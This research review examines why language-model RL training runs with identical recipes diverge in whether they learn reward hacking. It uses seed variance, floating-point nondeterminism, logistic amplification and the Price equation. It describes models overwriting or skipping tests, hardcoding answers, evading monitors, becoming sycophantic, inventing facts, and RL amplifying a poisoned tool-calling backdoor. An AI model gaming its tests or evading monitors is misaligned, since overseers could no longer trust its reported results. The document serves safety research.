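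A later EleutherAI experiment supports the same conclusion. According to the model card for *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci* (EleutherAI, 2026), the group trained a Qwen3-8B model on documents about exploits and then ran GRPO on different selections of the problems. The model reached near-total exploitation within tens of steps on selections rich in the three types of exploit it already tended to use, but not on selections where those types were scarce. Both sets of runs began with the same model, so this is a difference between settings.

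### No fixed ranking of models

EleutherAI found a difference between model families using supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. The group fine-tuned several models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 other types. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35 percent of the new exploits when the prompt asked for them. When the prompt didn't ask, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25 percent of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5 percent.

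GPT-OSS looks like the family more prone to hacking in this experiment, but the less prone one in the AI Security Institute's document-trained runs. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a varied set of hackable coding environments. They planted no knowledge of the hacks, but both models found some fairly easily, with help from a curriculum designed to encourage exploration. The same GPT-OSS model failed to hack in two runs after reading 70,000 documents about hacks, so a claim that one model hacks and another doesn't is safe only for the setting in which it was tested.

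The two models in that study also differed from each other. In SWE-Fixer, a set of software-repair tasks, GPT-OSS learned to make the test framework skip every test, but Kimi never found a hack. In another environment, GPT-OSS mostly overwrote the tests or read the expected answers from files, while Kimi mostly hardcoded the expected answers. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before hacking, but the researchers never saw Kimi announce a hack. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that the gap on SWE-Fixer might be due to Kimi's lower initial tendency to hack or their trouble finding good hyperparameters for it. They also acknowledge that they may have tried too few seeds. Without repeated runs of each model, chance could also explain the gap.

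### Garbled output, sycophancy and invented facts

Runs also differ in whether the model degenerates, meaning that its share of correct answers falls below half its starting level without any ordinary hacking. This happened in 12 of the 670 runs that Wong and colleagues trained for their 2026 paper. Some of these models returned a one-line program that made no attempt at the problem, or printed "Hello, world!". Others filled the answer with blank lines, or began a sensible solution that turned into fragments of words in several languages.

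Twelve of the 670 runs degenerated, which is less than 2 percent. Ten of the twelve had a monitor. In the condition with the heaviest penalty, which was scaled to the monitor's score, 40 percent of the seeds degenerated. In the other two runs, the reward gave partial credit for passing some of the tests, and the answers suddenly grew until every one hit the length limit. One of those two runs had no loophole to exploit, so a model can degenerate in this way even when no hack is available.

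The paper counts degenerate runs as runs that hacked, because most of them had found a way around the monitor. The ten-seed study in *HACKTRACE* listed its two collapsed runs separately, so the two papers' percentages need to be adjusted before they can be compared. Yudelson and Ivanov saw milder degeneration near the end of their GPT-OSS run, where a small fraction of rollouts contained random tokens, and they discarded that part of the run.

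Misleading reasoning is harder to classify. Golechha and colleagues noticed that Olmo models trained with a stronger KL penalty more often reasoned as if they were solving the problem honestly and then submitted a hack. The two Olmo-7B runs they compared differed only in the penalty and had similar hacking rates. They don't claim that the penalty caused the change, because they didn't repeat the comparison with more seeds. That caution seems right, because two Olmo-7B runs with identical settings ended up far apart on Frame Colleague.

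So far, the evidence shows much less divergence for sycophancy and invented facts. Wong and colleagues built a medical environment in which a model earns one point for agreeing with a physician's answer and half a point for agreeing with a patient's mistaken suggestion. The model became more sycophantic, even though correct answers earned twice as many points. The paper reports this as an average over ten seeds and doesn't count how many runs became sycophantic, because the model already agreed with some patients' mistaken suggestions before training.

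In a third environment, the model wrote short biographies, and the reward gave double weight to the number of factual claims. The model learned to pack its answers with invented dates and names. The score for detail rose from 0.30 to 0.96, and the share of claims that the checker could confirm fell from 0.23 to 0.11. Both final averages have a standard error of 0.01 over ten seeds, which implies that individual runs typically differed from the average by about 0.03. A split into two clusters would have produced a much larger spread, so all ten runs must have ended with nearly the same scores.

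The rarity of an exploit before training doesn't guarantee that seeds will diverge. Attempts to overwrite the tests appeared in fewer than one answer in a thousand before training, yet on the hard LeetCode problems this exploit took over in all ten runs. Invented facts were already common before training, so every seed could start reinforcing them immediately without having to discover them.

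## Why do runs of the same recipe diverge?

On the easier LeetCode problems, six of ten runs of one recipe learned to hack. Runs of the same recipe can differ by chance in their initial weights, the order of tasks, the sampling of rollouts, the behavior of the environment or grader, the hardware's arithmetic, and the timing of parts that run in parallel. The random seed usually controls the initial weights, task order, and sampling, and often the environment or grader. It does not control arithmetic or timing, so two runs with the same seed can still diverge.

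### Where chance enters the loop

A game-playing agent usually starts with random weights, so the starting agent differs between seeds. Language-model runs all start from the same pretrained weights, and if training updates those weights directly, the starting model is the same in every run. To save memory, many teams instead train a LoRA adapter, a pair of small matrices, A and B, whose product is added to a frozen weight matrix. Usually, A starts with random values and B starts at zero. Their product is then zero, so every run still starts with the same behavior, but the first update to B depends on A. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) and *DAGent* (2026) both used the seed to set the adapter's starting values and the order of the data.

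Task order matters because it affects whether the first hacks appear on hard problems, where GRPO reinforces them most. But it can't be the only source of divergence, since Deng and colleagues saw t50 vary even between runs with the same prompt order. They conclude that the onset of hacking depends on the recipe and chance events during training as well as the model's initial tendency to hack.

Rollouts vary because the model draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random from its predicted probabilities. At Qwen3-4B's starting rate of 0.09 percent, a step with 256 rollouts contains an average of 0.23 attempts to overwrite the tests. About one run in ten would have no attempts in its first ten steps, while others would have several.

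The environment can add randomness. Some versions of the Atari games use "sticky actions", in which the game repeats the player's previous move a quarter of the time instead of making the new one. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026), which trained language-model agents on simulated shopping and household tasks, gave the environments a separate random seed. Graders can be random too. The 90 percent accurate monitor in the LeetCode experiments had errors added at random, and a language-model judge that samples its verdict can give the same answer different scores.

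Computers round numbers, so the order of a sum can change its result. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ equals 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) equals 0.1. Graphics processors split long sums among many cores, and some operations add the pieces in whatever order the cores finish, so the same sum can vary between runs. *Forking* (2026), a study of overfitting, reports that training runs repeated with the same seed already differed in loss by about 0.00001 at step 2.

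Rounding differences this small can change a rollout. The seed fixes the random number used to draw each token, but a slight shift in the probabilities can make the same number select a different token. Suppose rounding changes the outcome of one draw in 100,000. A step with 256 rollouts of 500 tokens each has 128,000 draws, so about one token per step would change, and the rest of that rollout could then differ.

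In asynchronous systems, some machines generate rollouts while others update the model, so timing can affect training. Golechha and colleagues trained this way, using rollouts generated by weights one step behind the latest. In more loosely synchronized systems, each update uses whichever rollouts are ready, so a network delay can change which attempts the model learns from and how old they are. It is unclear how much timing contributes to differences in reward hacking.

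### Varying one source at a time

Researchers noticed how large the combined effect could be before they separated its sources. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained ten runs on HalfCheetah, the running task from Irpan's example, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group's learning curves. A standard statistical test comparing the groups, averaged over training, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. A reader who saw the two curves labeled as different algorithms would have concluded that one algorithm was better.

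The p-value of 0.0016 makes the split look somewhat more unusual than it was. Ten runs can form two groups of five in only 126 ways, so even the most lopsided division would occur by chance 0.8 percent of the time, five times the p-value. But *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) had already reported such splits for two algorithms. It also noted that several codebases included a search for the best seed. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

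An experimenter can test which source of variation matters by fixing all of them and then letting one vary. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with an agent learning the Atari game Breakout. Their algorithm stores past experience and trains on random samples of it, called minibatches. They gave each source its own random number generator and switched on deterministic arithmetic, and five runs then produced identical results. Next, they let one source vary at a time, with five runs for each.

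| Source allowed to vary | Average final score | Standard deviation | Relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 146.7 | 0 | 0% |
| Minibatch sampling | 132.8 | 8.9 | 7% |
| Graphics processor arithmetic | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12% |
| Random exploratory moves | 126.9 | 21.4 | 17% |
| Sticky actions in the game | 29.0 | 10.9 | 38% |
| Initial weights | 108.6 | 47.4 | 44% |

Rounding alone produced a spread of 12 percent, even though those five agents had the same starting network, exploratory moves and game. The ranking in the table is much less secure, because a standard deviation estimated from five runs is typically off by about a third. Minibatch sampling comes last by final score, but its spread rises to 21 percent when measured by each run's best score, because one agent briefly scored over 200. Sticky actions also made the game harder, so the agents in that row were playing a different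 game from the others. Among the final scores, Nagarajan and colleagues found a significant difference between initial weights and processor arithmetic, but only at the lenient 10 percent level.

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) used 100 runs per source of nondeterminism, which reduces the error in each standard deviation to about 7 percent. They worked on supervised learning, training a small network to classify images.

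| Source allowed to vary | Standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 |
| Order of the images | 0.25 |
| Random crops and flips of the images | 0.23 |
| Graphics processor arithmetic | 0.22 |
| All four together | 0.26 |
| One weight changed by the smallest possible amount | 0.21 |

The last row comes from an experiment in which every run had the same settings and seeds, except that the researchers moved a single starting weight to the next number the computer could represent. This change produced nearly as much variation as redrawing every starting weight. In one pair of runs, the accuracies differed by 0.2 points after the first pass through the data and by 10.4 points after the third. A small language model showed the same pattern, but the predictions of a network with no hidden layer stayed the same after the change.

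The image classifiers all had final accuracies near 90 percent, but any two of them disagreed on about 11 percent of the test images. Runs with similar scores can therefore behave differently, and this happens in language-model reinforcement learning too. In *QLPO* (2026), three GRPO runs of a 7B model had an average accuracy of 68.7 percent, with a standard deviation of only 0.5 points. Their answers averaged 9,256 tokens, with a standard deviation of 1,076, or 12 percent of the average. When rewards mainly track correctness, runs can still differ a lot in other ways.

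### Why the contributions do not add up

If the four sources in the image experiment contributed independently to the final accuracy, their variances would add, giving a combined standard deviation of √(0.23² + 0.25² + 0.23² + 0.22²) = 0.47 points. The measured standard deviation was 0.26 points, hardly more than any source produced alone.

Changing a second source of randomness may not add to the variance between runs. Suppose a recipe has a 60 percent chance of producing a hacking run, and changing any one source completely redraws the outcome. If only the task order changes, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the rollout sampling changes too, the outcome is still a single draw with a 60 percent chance of hacking, so the variance is still 0.24.

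Under these conditions, the divergence can't be divided into percentages by source, such as a share for rollout sampling. Any one source can produce nearly all of the divergence when the others are fixed, and removing one changes almost nothing while another remains. If half of the runs still hack after the task order is fixed, that doesn't show that task order has no effect on whether runs diverge.

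In the Breakout experiment, rounding differences took tens of thousands of steps to change the agent's moves, and the final spread between runs was smaller than with different initial weights. A source of variation that acts late or weakly may not change the outcome much before training ends.

A newer result for language models fits the pattern. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports how much the final loss of a 300-million-parameter model varied between runs. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources contributed independently, varying both would give 0.0105. Each condition had only five models, so the estimates are too uncertain to rule that out.

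### Is high variance avoidable?

Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, studied simulated robots that learned to move from camera images. They ran 40 seeds on each of five tasks, and the results varied widely between runs. On the walking task, most runs learned well, while a few failed early and never recovered. To test whether unlucky starting weights caused the failures, the researchers trained pairs of runs that shared their initial weights and first experiences but had independent randomness afterwards. The scores within a pair were almost uncorrelated, so starting with the initial weights of a successful run did not make a second success more likely.

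The failures came from the network's design. Its outputs passed through a function that flattens out at −1 and 1. In failed runs, the function's inputs were so large that its outputs stayed at those limits, so the updates were close to zero and the robot stopped learning. When Bjorck and colleagues rescaled the network's internal values to a fixed size, the standard deviation across seeds on the walking task fell from 350 to 7 and the average score rose from 769 to 962. Combining several fixes reduced the average standard deviation over 21 tasks by more than a factor of three.

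This is good evidence that large differences between runs can come from a fixable flaw in the recipe. For reward hacking, however, a smaller spread isn't necessarily an improvement, because runs can also be consistent by all hacking, as all ten unmonitored runs did on the hard LeetCode problems. In the robot experiments, four of the five tasks with the largest remaining spread had sparse rewards, where the agent rarely earns anything until it finds the right behavior. A rare exploit is similar in that a run can't reinforce it before sampling it, so fixes for numerical stability may reduce the spread less for hacking than they did for walking.

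### Rounding in language-model systems

Language-model training has a source of arithmetic differences that the older experiments did not cover. To save time, the software that generates text processes many requests together, and the number of requests in a batch affects how the processor splits up its sums. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) identifies this as the main reason that the same prompt gives different answers even when the model always picks its most probable token. In one test, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, but at the next token 992 went on to place Richard Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City".

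The researchers rewrote the relevant operations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 answers became identical. The change slowed a speed test from 26 seconds to 42. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the developers of the serving software SGLang later cut the slowdown to about 34 percent and, with another project, made whole reinforcement learning runs reproducible. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) addresses a related problem, in which results change with the number of processors sharing the model.

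Reproducible training lets researchers replay a run in which the model hacked its reward and study how it happened, but it doesn't make hacking less likely. If 40 percent of seeds lead to a hack, each of those seeds will now do so every time, and a team that picks a new seed at random still has a 40 percent chance of getting a hack.

Rounding can also push training in a consistent direction. Most systems generate rollouts with one program and compute updates with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. The update then treats the rollouts as if the second program's slightly different version of the model had written them. In a mathematics experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the reward collapsed partway through a run that did not correct for this mismatch. Training went smoothly in a run that corrected for it by reweighting the rollouts, and in another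 where the two programs' probabilities matched exactly. Each condition had only one run, so chance could have played a part.

*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) supports this more broadly, finding that the mismatch alone can destabilize training in many setups. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch grows together with noise in the updates, rather than being a fixed numerical error. It reports that lowering the learning rate when answers suddenly get longer keeps training stable. Both papers could be right if rounding starts the problem and the learning rate determines whether it grows. Either way, this kind of collapse can stop a run before it has had a fair chance to discover an exploit.

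### Forking a run to date the divergence

Varying one source of randomness shows what can make runs diverge, but not when their outcomes become fixed. To find out when, an experimenter can save a checkpoint partway through a run, continue several copies from it with different randomness, and see whether they reach the same outcome.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used this design on image classifiers. They trained two copies from the same checkpoint with different data orders and image crops, then tested networks whose weights were mixtures of the two. They counted the outcome as fixed if the mixtures performed as well as the copies. This happened after 1.5 and 3 percent of training for two networks on a small dataset, and after 16 and 20 percent for two larger networks on ImageNet. Copies from later checkpoints also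 train for less time, which might explain why they end up closer together, so the researchers repeated the small-dataset test with full-length training for every copy and got the same results.

*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) also found an early chaotic phase in which tiny changes reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge. The effect faded quickly as training went on. Summers and Dinneen measured final accuracy and got a different answer. They kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data, then introduced randomness, and the final accuracies varied nearly as much as when the randomness was there from the start. The results are compatible because two networks can be close enough to mix and still make different mistakes, so when an outcome becomes fixed depends on which outcome is measured.

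Supervised networks also see the same examples regardless of what they have learned, whereas a reinforcement learning model generates its own. A run can sample its first well-rewarded hack late in training, so there is little reason to expect the first few percent of training to determine its outcome.

To date the divergence in reward hacking, an experimenter would fork several parent runs at several steps and record q, the share of each parent's copies that end up hacking. If p is the recipe's per-run probability, the share of the variation already fixed at a given step is

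share fixed = 1 − (average of q(1 − q)) / (p(1 − p))

The table applies this to invented data for four parent runs and a per-run probability of 50 percent.

| Step of the fork | Parent 1 | Parent 2 | Parent 3 | Parent 4 | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 50 | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| 100 | 100% | 90% | 10% | 0% | 82% |
| 150 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

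Most of the divergence in this example happens between steps 50 and 100. The share of variation already fixed equals the expected correlation between two copies of the same parent. Bjorck and colleagues found correlations near zero, so the initial weights and first experiences had determined almost none of the variation. Using few copies per parent biases the estimated share upward. With ten copies per parent, chance differences would make about 10 percent of the variation look fixed at step 0.

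A clean fork has to restore more than the model's weights. In *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each copy also inherits the state of the optimizer (the part of the program that computes updates), the simulator and the random number generators, and the experimenter then changes only the randomness under study. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) describes a similar design for language models. A new "retraining seed" changes both the prompt order and the sampling of rollouts, while a new "execution configuration" keeps the seed and changes only the low-level arithmetic. A "continuation key" changes only the rollouts sampled after a run is restored partway through. These three comparisons would separate most of the sources of divergence that matter for language models if they were applied to a recipe that produces reward hacking in some runs.

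Runs that start from the same checkpoint can't show how much results vary because of earlier training. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) notes this limit for its three seeds, which share the earlier stages of training. The limit also applies to nearly every language-model result on reward hacking, because all of a recipe's runs start from one pretrained model. A second model pretrained the same way might hack more or less often.

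### Noise in testing a finished model

The same weights can produce different test scores. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues tested each of nine finished models 20 times on mathematics benchmarks. The standard deviation of the scores ranged from 5 to 15 percentage points. Scores varied most on small benchmarks such as AIME'24, which has 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Scores for the same model also varied by up to 8 percent between computing clusters. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten evaluations on small benchmarks.

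More testing reduces sampling noise but not the randomness of training. If a finished model hacks in a share h of its answers, a test with n independent answers has a standard error of √(h(1 − h)/n). For a model that hacks half the time, that is 5 percentage points with 100 answers and 0.5 with 10,000. But the larger test still covers only one run of the recipe. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the variance between training runs was about twice the sampling variance that researchers usually report, so error bars based on the test alone would have been much too narrow.

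A single trained model can also have two typical behaviors. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained agents on five Atari games with ten seeds per algorithm and had each agent play 100 games. On Q*bert, with one algorithm, even a single agent's scores fell into two clusters, and the average of 2,425 was among the least common scores. On Space Invaders, the two clusters appeared when the researchers pooled the scores of all ten agents. A pooled chart can look much the same in both cases, but only differences between agents are evidence that training runs diverged. Clary and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the full distribution of scores for several seeds. This requires little extra compute because playing more games with a trained agent takes far less than training another one.

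## Why is the change often abrupt?

A run can go for dozens of steps with almost no hacking and then hack in most of its rollouts a few dozen steps later. The model first has to sample the exploit (discovery), which depends on luck. Repeated updates then make the exploit more common (amplification), and its frequency tends to follow a curve that starts out too low to notice. The change can therefore look abrupt without anything sudden happening inside the model.

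### Discovery

Suppose every rollout has the same probability p of containing the exploit. The probability that N rollouts all miss it is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one exploit is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Before training, Qwen3-4B tried to overwrite the LeetCode tests in 0.09 percent of its answers. At that rate, a step with 256 rollouts has about a 21 percent chance of including at least one attempt, so about half of all runs would sample the exploit within three steps. Over 200 steps, a run would sample it about 46 times even if training never made it more common. Luck in sampling can therefore shift the onset of this exploit by some steps, but it can't explain why a run never hacks.

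For an exploit with a probability of one in a million, luck matters much more. A 200-step run has 51,200 rollouts, so only about 5 percent of runs ever sample the exploit. In the other 95 percent, the flaw in the reward has no effect on training. Half of all runs would need more than 2,700 steps to sample the exploit once.

The formula overstates the chance of discovery if the exploit occurs on only a few prompts. Suppose the 0.09 percent comes entirely from 1 percent of the prompts, on which the model attempts the exploit 9 percent of the time. With 16 prompts per step and 16 rollouts for each, most steps would contain none of those prompts, and the chance of sampling the exploit would be about 12 percent per step instead of 21 percent. Training on other behavior can also change the exploit's probability before the first discovery.

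### Amplification

Suppose the exploit earns a reward of 1 on a problem that the model otherwise always fails, and it appears once in a group of G rollouts. The group's mean reward is 1/G and its standard deviation is √(G − 1)/G, so GRPO gives the exploit an advantage of

(1 − 1/G) / (√(G − 1)/G) = √(G − 1)

If k of the G rollouts in a group contain the exploit, each of those k gets an advantage of √((G − k)/k). In a group of 16, the advantage is 3.87 when one rollout contains the exploit, 1 when eight do, and 0.26 when 15 do. The 3.87 matches the LeetCode example because the size of the reward cancels out.

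The simplest model of what happens next assumes that every update multiplies the odds of hacking by the same factor. The odds are the hack rate h divided by 1 − h. If the factor is e^s, where s is the selection strength, then after t steps

h/(1 − h) = e^(st) × p/(1 − p)

This equation describes a logistic curve, which is S-shaped. Setting h to one half gives

t50 = ln((1 − p)/p) / s

For p = 0.09 percent, the logarithm is about 7.0. Wong and colleagues saw hacking start after roughly 80 to 100 steps in their unprotected runs, so a selection strength of 0.07 per step is a reasonable guess. The table shows the resulting curve.

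| Step | Hack rate | Expected hacks among 256 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09% | 0.2 |
| 25 | 0.5% | 1.3 |
| 50 | 2.9% | 7 |
| 75 | 15% | 38 |
| 100 | 50% | 127 |
| 125 | 85% | 218 |
| 150 | 97% | 248 |

The odds grow by about 7 percent at every step, but the hack rate rises less than 3 percentage points in the first 50 steps and 47 in the next 50. It reaches 10 percent after 69 steps and 90 percent after another 63.

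Growth from a rarer exploit looks more abrupt because the hack rate stays low for longer before rising just as fast. If p were one in a million and selection strength were unchanged, the hack rate would take 166 steps to reach 10 percent, then the same 63 steps to reach 90 percent.

In that example, the formula for the smooth curve puts t50 at step 197 for every run, but about 95 percent of 200-step runs would never sample the exploit and so would have nothing to amplify. The logistic curve is the two-strategy case of replicator dynamics, a set of equations from evolutionary theory for how successful strategies spread. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi, who study learning among several agents, note that such models often average out random effects. The smooth curve describes a single run well only once the exploit appears in most batches.

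The selection strength may not be constant either. If the model were just a table with separate adjustable scores for hacking and not hacking on each prompt, GRPO would shift the log-odds of hacking by an amount proportional to √(k(G − k)), where k is the number of hacks in a group of G rollouts. With 16 rollouts, this square root is 0 if none of them hack, 3.9 if one does and 8 if half do. At a hack rate of 0.09 percent, most groups contain no hacks, so the average shift is about 140 times smaller than at a hack rate of one half.

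Under this rule, growth starts more slowly than on a logistic curve and finishes more abruptly. Halving a small starting rate roughly doubles the time to t50. With constant selection of strength s, the same halving adds only ln(2)/s steps, or about ten when s is 0.07.

### The Price equation

The Price equation describes growth without assuming constant selection. George Price introduced it in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait from one generation to the next. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the same equation for a model in training. In this version, a trait is any measurable property of a response, such as whether it contains an exploit.

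Let z be the trait score of a response, and let T be the average score over everything the model might produce. An update multiplies the probability of each response by some factor ω. To get the new average, we weight each response's score by its ω, so the change is

ΔT = E[ωz] − E[z]

The new probabilities still add up to one, so the average of ω is 1. We can therefore replace E[z] with E[ω]E[z], and the right-hand side becomes the definition of a covariance:

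ΔT = Cov(ω, z)

A trait becomes more common when updates favor the responses that have it, whatever the reason. The derivation assumes that an update can't give probability to a response that had none, and that a response keeps its score for the trait. The second assumption holds for a hack visible in the text. If the trait is a pattern in the model's internal activations, the same response can score differently after the update, and the equation needs a second term, E[ωΔz], for that change.

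For an exploit, z is 1 if the response contains it and 0 if not, so the covariance simplifies to

Δh = h(1 − h) × (average ω of hacks − average ω of other responses)

Suppose 2 percent of rollouts hack and an update makes each of those responses 1.10 times as likely. All other responses together become 0.998 times as likely. The difference between these two multipliers is 0.102, so the hack rate rises by 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.102, or 0.2 percentage points. If this difference stays small and constant, the hack rate h grows logistically. Each increase is proportional to h(1 − h), which is tiny when hacking is rare and largest when h is one half, so the same pressure raises the hack rate slowly at first and much faster once hacking is common.

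Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on sycophancy by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on arithmetic questions with four options. In five conditions, each prompt included a user's suggested answer, which was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time. A sixth condition had no suggestions. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Each condition had three seeds, making 18 runs of 100 updates each. To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked 512 questions with two different wrong suggestions and checked how far the answers moved with the suggestion.

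Models trained on suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test. In the other three conditions, changing the suggestion had almost no effect by the end of training. A random guess among four options is right 25 percent of the time, so copying a suggestion beats guessing only if the suggestions are right more often than that. The sharp split is between training conditions rather than between seeds, since an average near the maximum means that all three seeds must have learned to copy.

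Averaged over seeds, the equation's estimate of the total change in sycophancy was within 0.033 of the measured change, on a scale where a model that always copies scores 1. But the equation can't forecast changes by itself, because calculating ω requires the updated model. Soubki and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the equation as a way of accounting for changes. To predict a run's future, a researcher would also have to assume how ω will behave, for example that selection strength stays constant.

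In a second experiment, they followed 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model through 20 updates on grade-school math problems. Features that accompanied correct answers before training generally became more active, and those that accompanied wrong answers less active. The size and course of the changes varied across features, so the initial correlation indicated the direction of change but not its size.

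Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more common. The researchers checked it on several models and training pipelines. Identifying each pressure matters because the covariance in the Price equation gives only their total effect. An exploit might spread because the reward favors it directly or because it tends to appear alongside something else that earns reward, and a developer would need a different fix in each case.

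### A test with hidden keywords

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports experiments that come close to a direct test of this model. The company trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, for 100 steps with a batch size of 128, and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. The total reward was

(1 − w) × visible reward + w × hidden reward

where the visible reward scores the task in the prompt, the hidden reward is 1 if the response contains the word, and w sets how much the word counts. The prompt never mentions the hidden reward. In one experiment, the task was to write a story about an ancient forest, and a separate run rewarded each of six words. The last column of the table solves the logistic formula for the selection strength.

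| Rewarded word | Share of responses before training | Steps to 50% | Implied selection strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 0.06 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 0.13 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 0.12 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 0.23 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 0.22 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 | none |

For the more common words, the results fit constant selection. The selection strengths calculated for "midnight" and "forgotten" are nearly the same. Prime Intellect also found that each doubling of the starting rate above about 1 percent reduced the number of steps by three to five, and the formula predicts a reduction of three at a strength of 0.23.

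With the same strength, the rare words "Tuesday", "copper" and "ocean" would have reached 50 percent after 28, 25 and 23 steps. If the time were instead inversely proportional to the starting rate, as in the table-based model, the result for "midnight" would imply about 180, 90 and 60 steps. The words actually took just over 100, 45 and 44 steps, which is between the two predictions in each case.

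Prime Intellect attributes the delay for rare words to an early "search" phase. Waiting for the first sample can explain only a small part of the delay. If 0.16 percent of samples contain "Tuesday", a batch of 128 has an 18 percent chance of including it, so most runs would sample the word within about five steps. Most of the delay must come from slow reinforcement early on, when few batches contain the word.

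These comparisons rest on very little data. Prime Intellect doesn't mention repeating any runs, so each row probably comes from a single run. The starting rates match counts of 1, 2, 3, 10, 50 and 535 in 640 responses. If those were the counts, the rate for "Tuesday" is based on one response, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.004 to 0.9 percent. The rates for "copper" and "ocean" both fall within that range, so the ranking of the three rare words is uncertain.

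Prime Intellect concludes that no level of rarity makes an exploit safe and that rare hacks are "just slow." In principle, this is true of any exploit the model can sample, if training continues long enough and the exploit stays available. But the rarest word it tested appeared in about one response in 640. If a word appeared in one response in a million, only about 1.3 percent of these 100-step runs would sample it even once.

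Reinforcement learning can amplify a behavior that starts at a rate too low to measure reliably, so a measured rate of zero doesn't mean there is nothing to amplify. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Zhang, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 on poisoned examples of calling a tool that an attacker controls. The attack then succeeded between 0 and 0.2 percent of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised this to between 40 and 98 percent on inputs like those used in training. The tool can return correct answers every time, so calling it earned more reward than the model's own attempts.

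The keyword experiments also show that rewarding one behavior can make others more common. When Prime Intellect rewarded "Tuesday", the share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points and the share containing "seven" by 12, apparently because the model switched to a kind of story in which all three words fit. Rewarding "copper", which already suited forest stories, barely changed how often the other words appeared. In terms of the Price equation, "iron" became more common because it appeared in the stories that the updates favored.

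### Task difficulty and the peak in variance

In another set of runs, Prime Intellect rewarded the model for using the word "silver" in short texts that also had to follow rules such as "use exactly five sentences." The hidden word spread faster or slower depending on how the program scored these rules.

| How the visible reward worked | Visible reward during training | Steps until half the responses contained "silver" |
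|---|---|---|
| Pass every rule | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Pass any one rule | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The hidden word spread fastest when the visible task was impossible or already solved. Prime Intellect attributes this to the visible and hidden rewards competing for a limited training signal. The GRPO formula suggests a more exact mechanism. If all the responses in a group get the same visible reward, only the hidden word distinguishes them, and a lone response containing it gets the full advantage of √(G − 1), however small the bonus. If the visible rewards differ, they increase the standard deviation by which the formula divides, so the bonus has less effect on the advantage.

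Suppose the word adds 0.1 points and the visible rewards have a standard deviation of 0.2. If only one response in a group of 16 contains the word, its advantage would be about 0.5 higher than the others' on average. If the visible rewards were all equal, its advantage would be 4.1 higher.

Each row of the table again appears to come from one run. Onset varied so much between repeats in Deng and colleagues' experiments that the order of the times at 47, 51 and 58 steps could easily change in a second set of runs. The twofold gap between 38 and 77 steps is more likely to be real, but repeats are needed to confirm it too.

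Prime Intellect's experiments with system prompts have the same problem, with only one run per condition. Telling the 1B model not to write about metals moved the takeoff of "silver" from step 64 to step 41, and giving it permission to optimize for any scoring pattern moved it to step 51. On a 3B model, the ban again made takeoff earlier, at step 53 instead of step 66, but the run with permission didn't take off within 100 steps. Chance could explain why permission had opposite effects on the two models.

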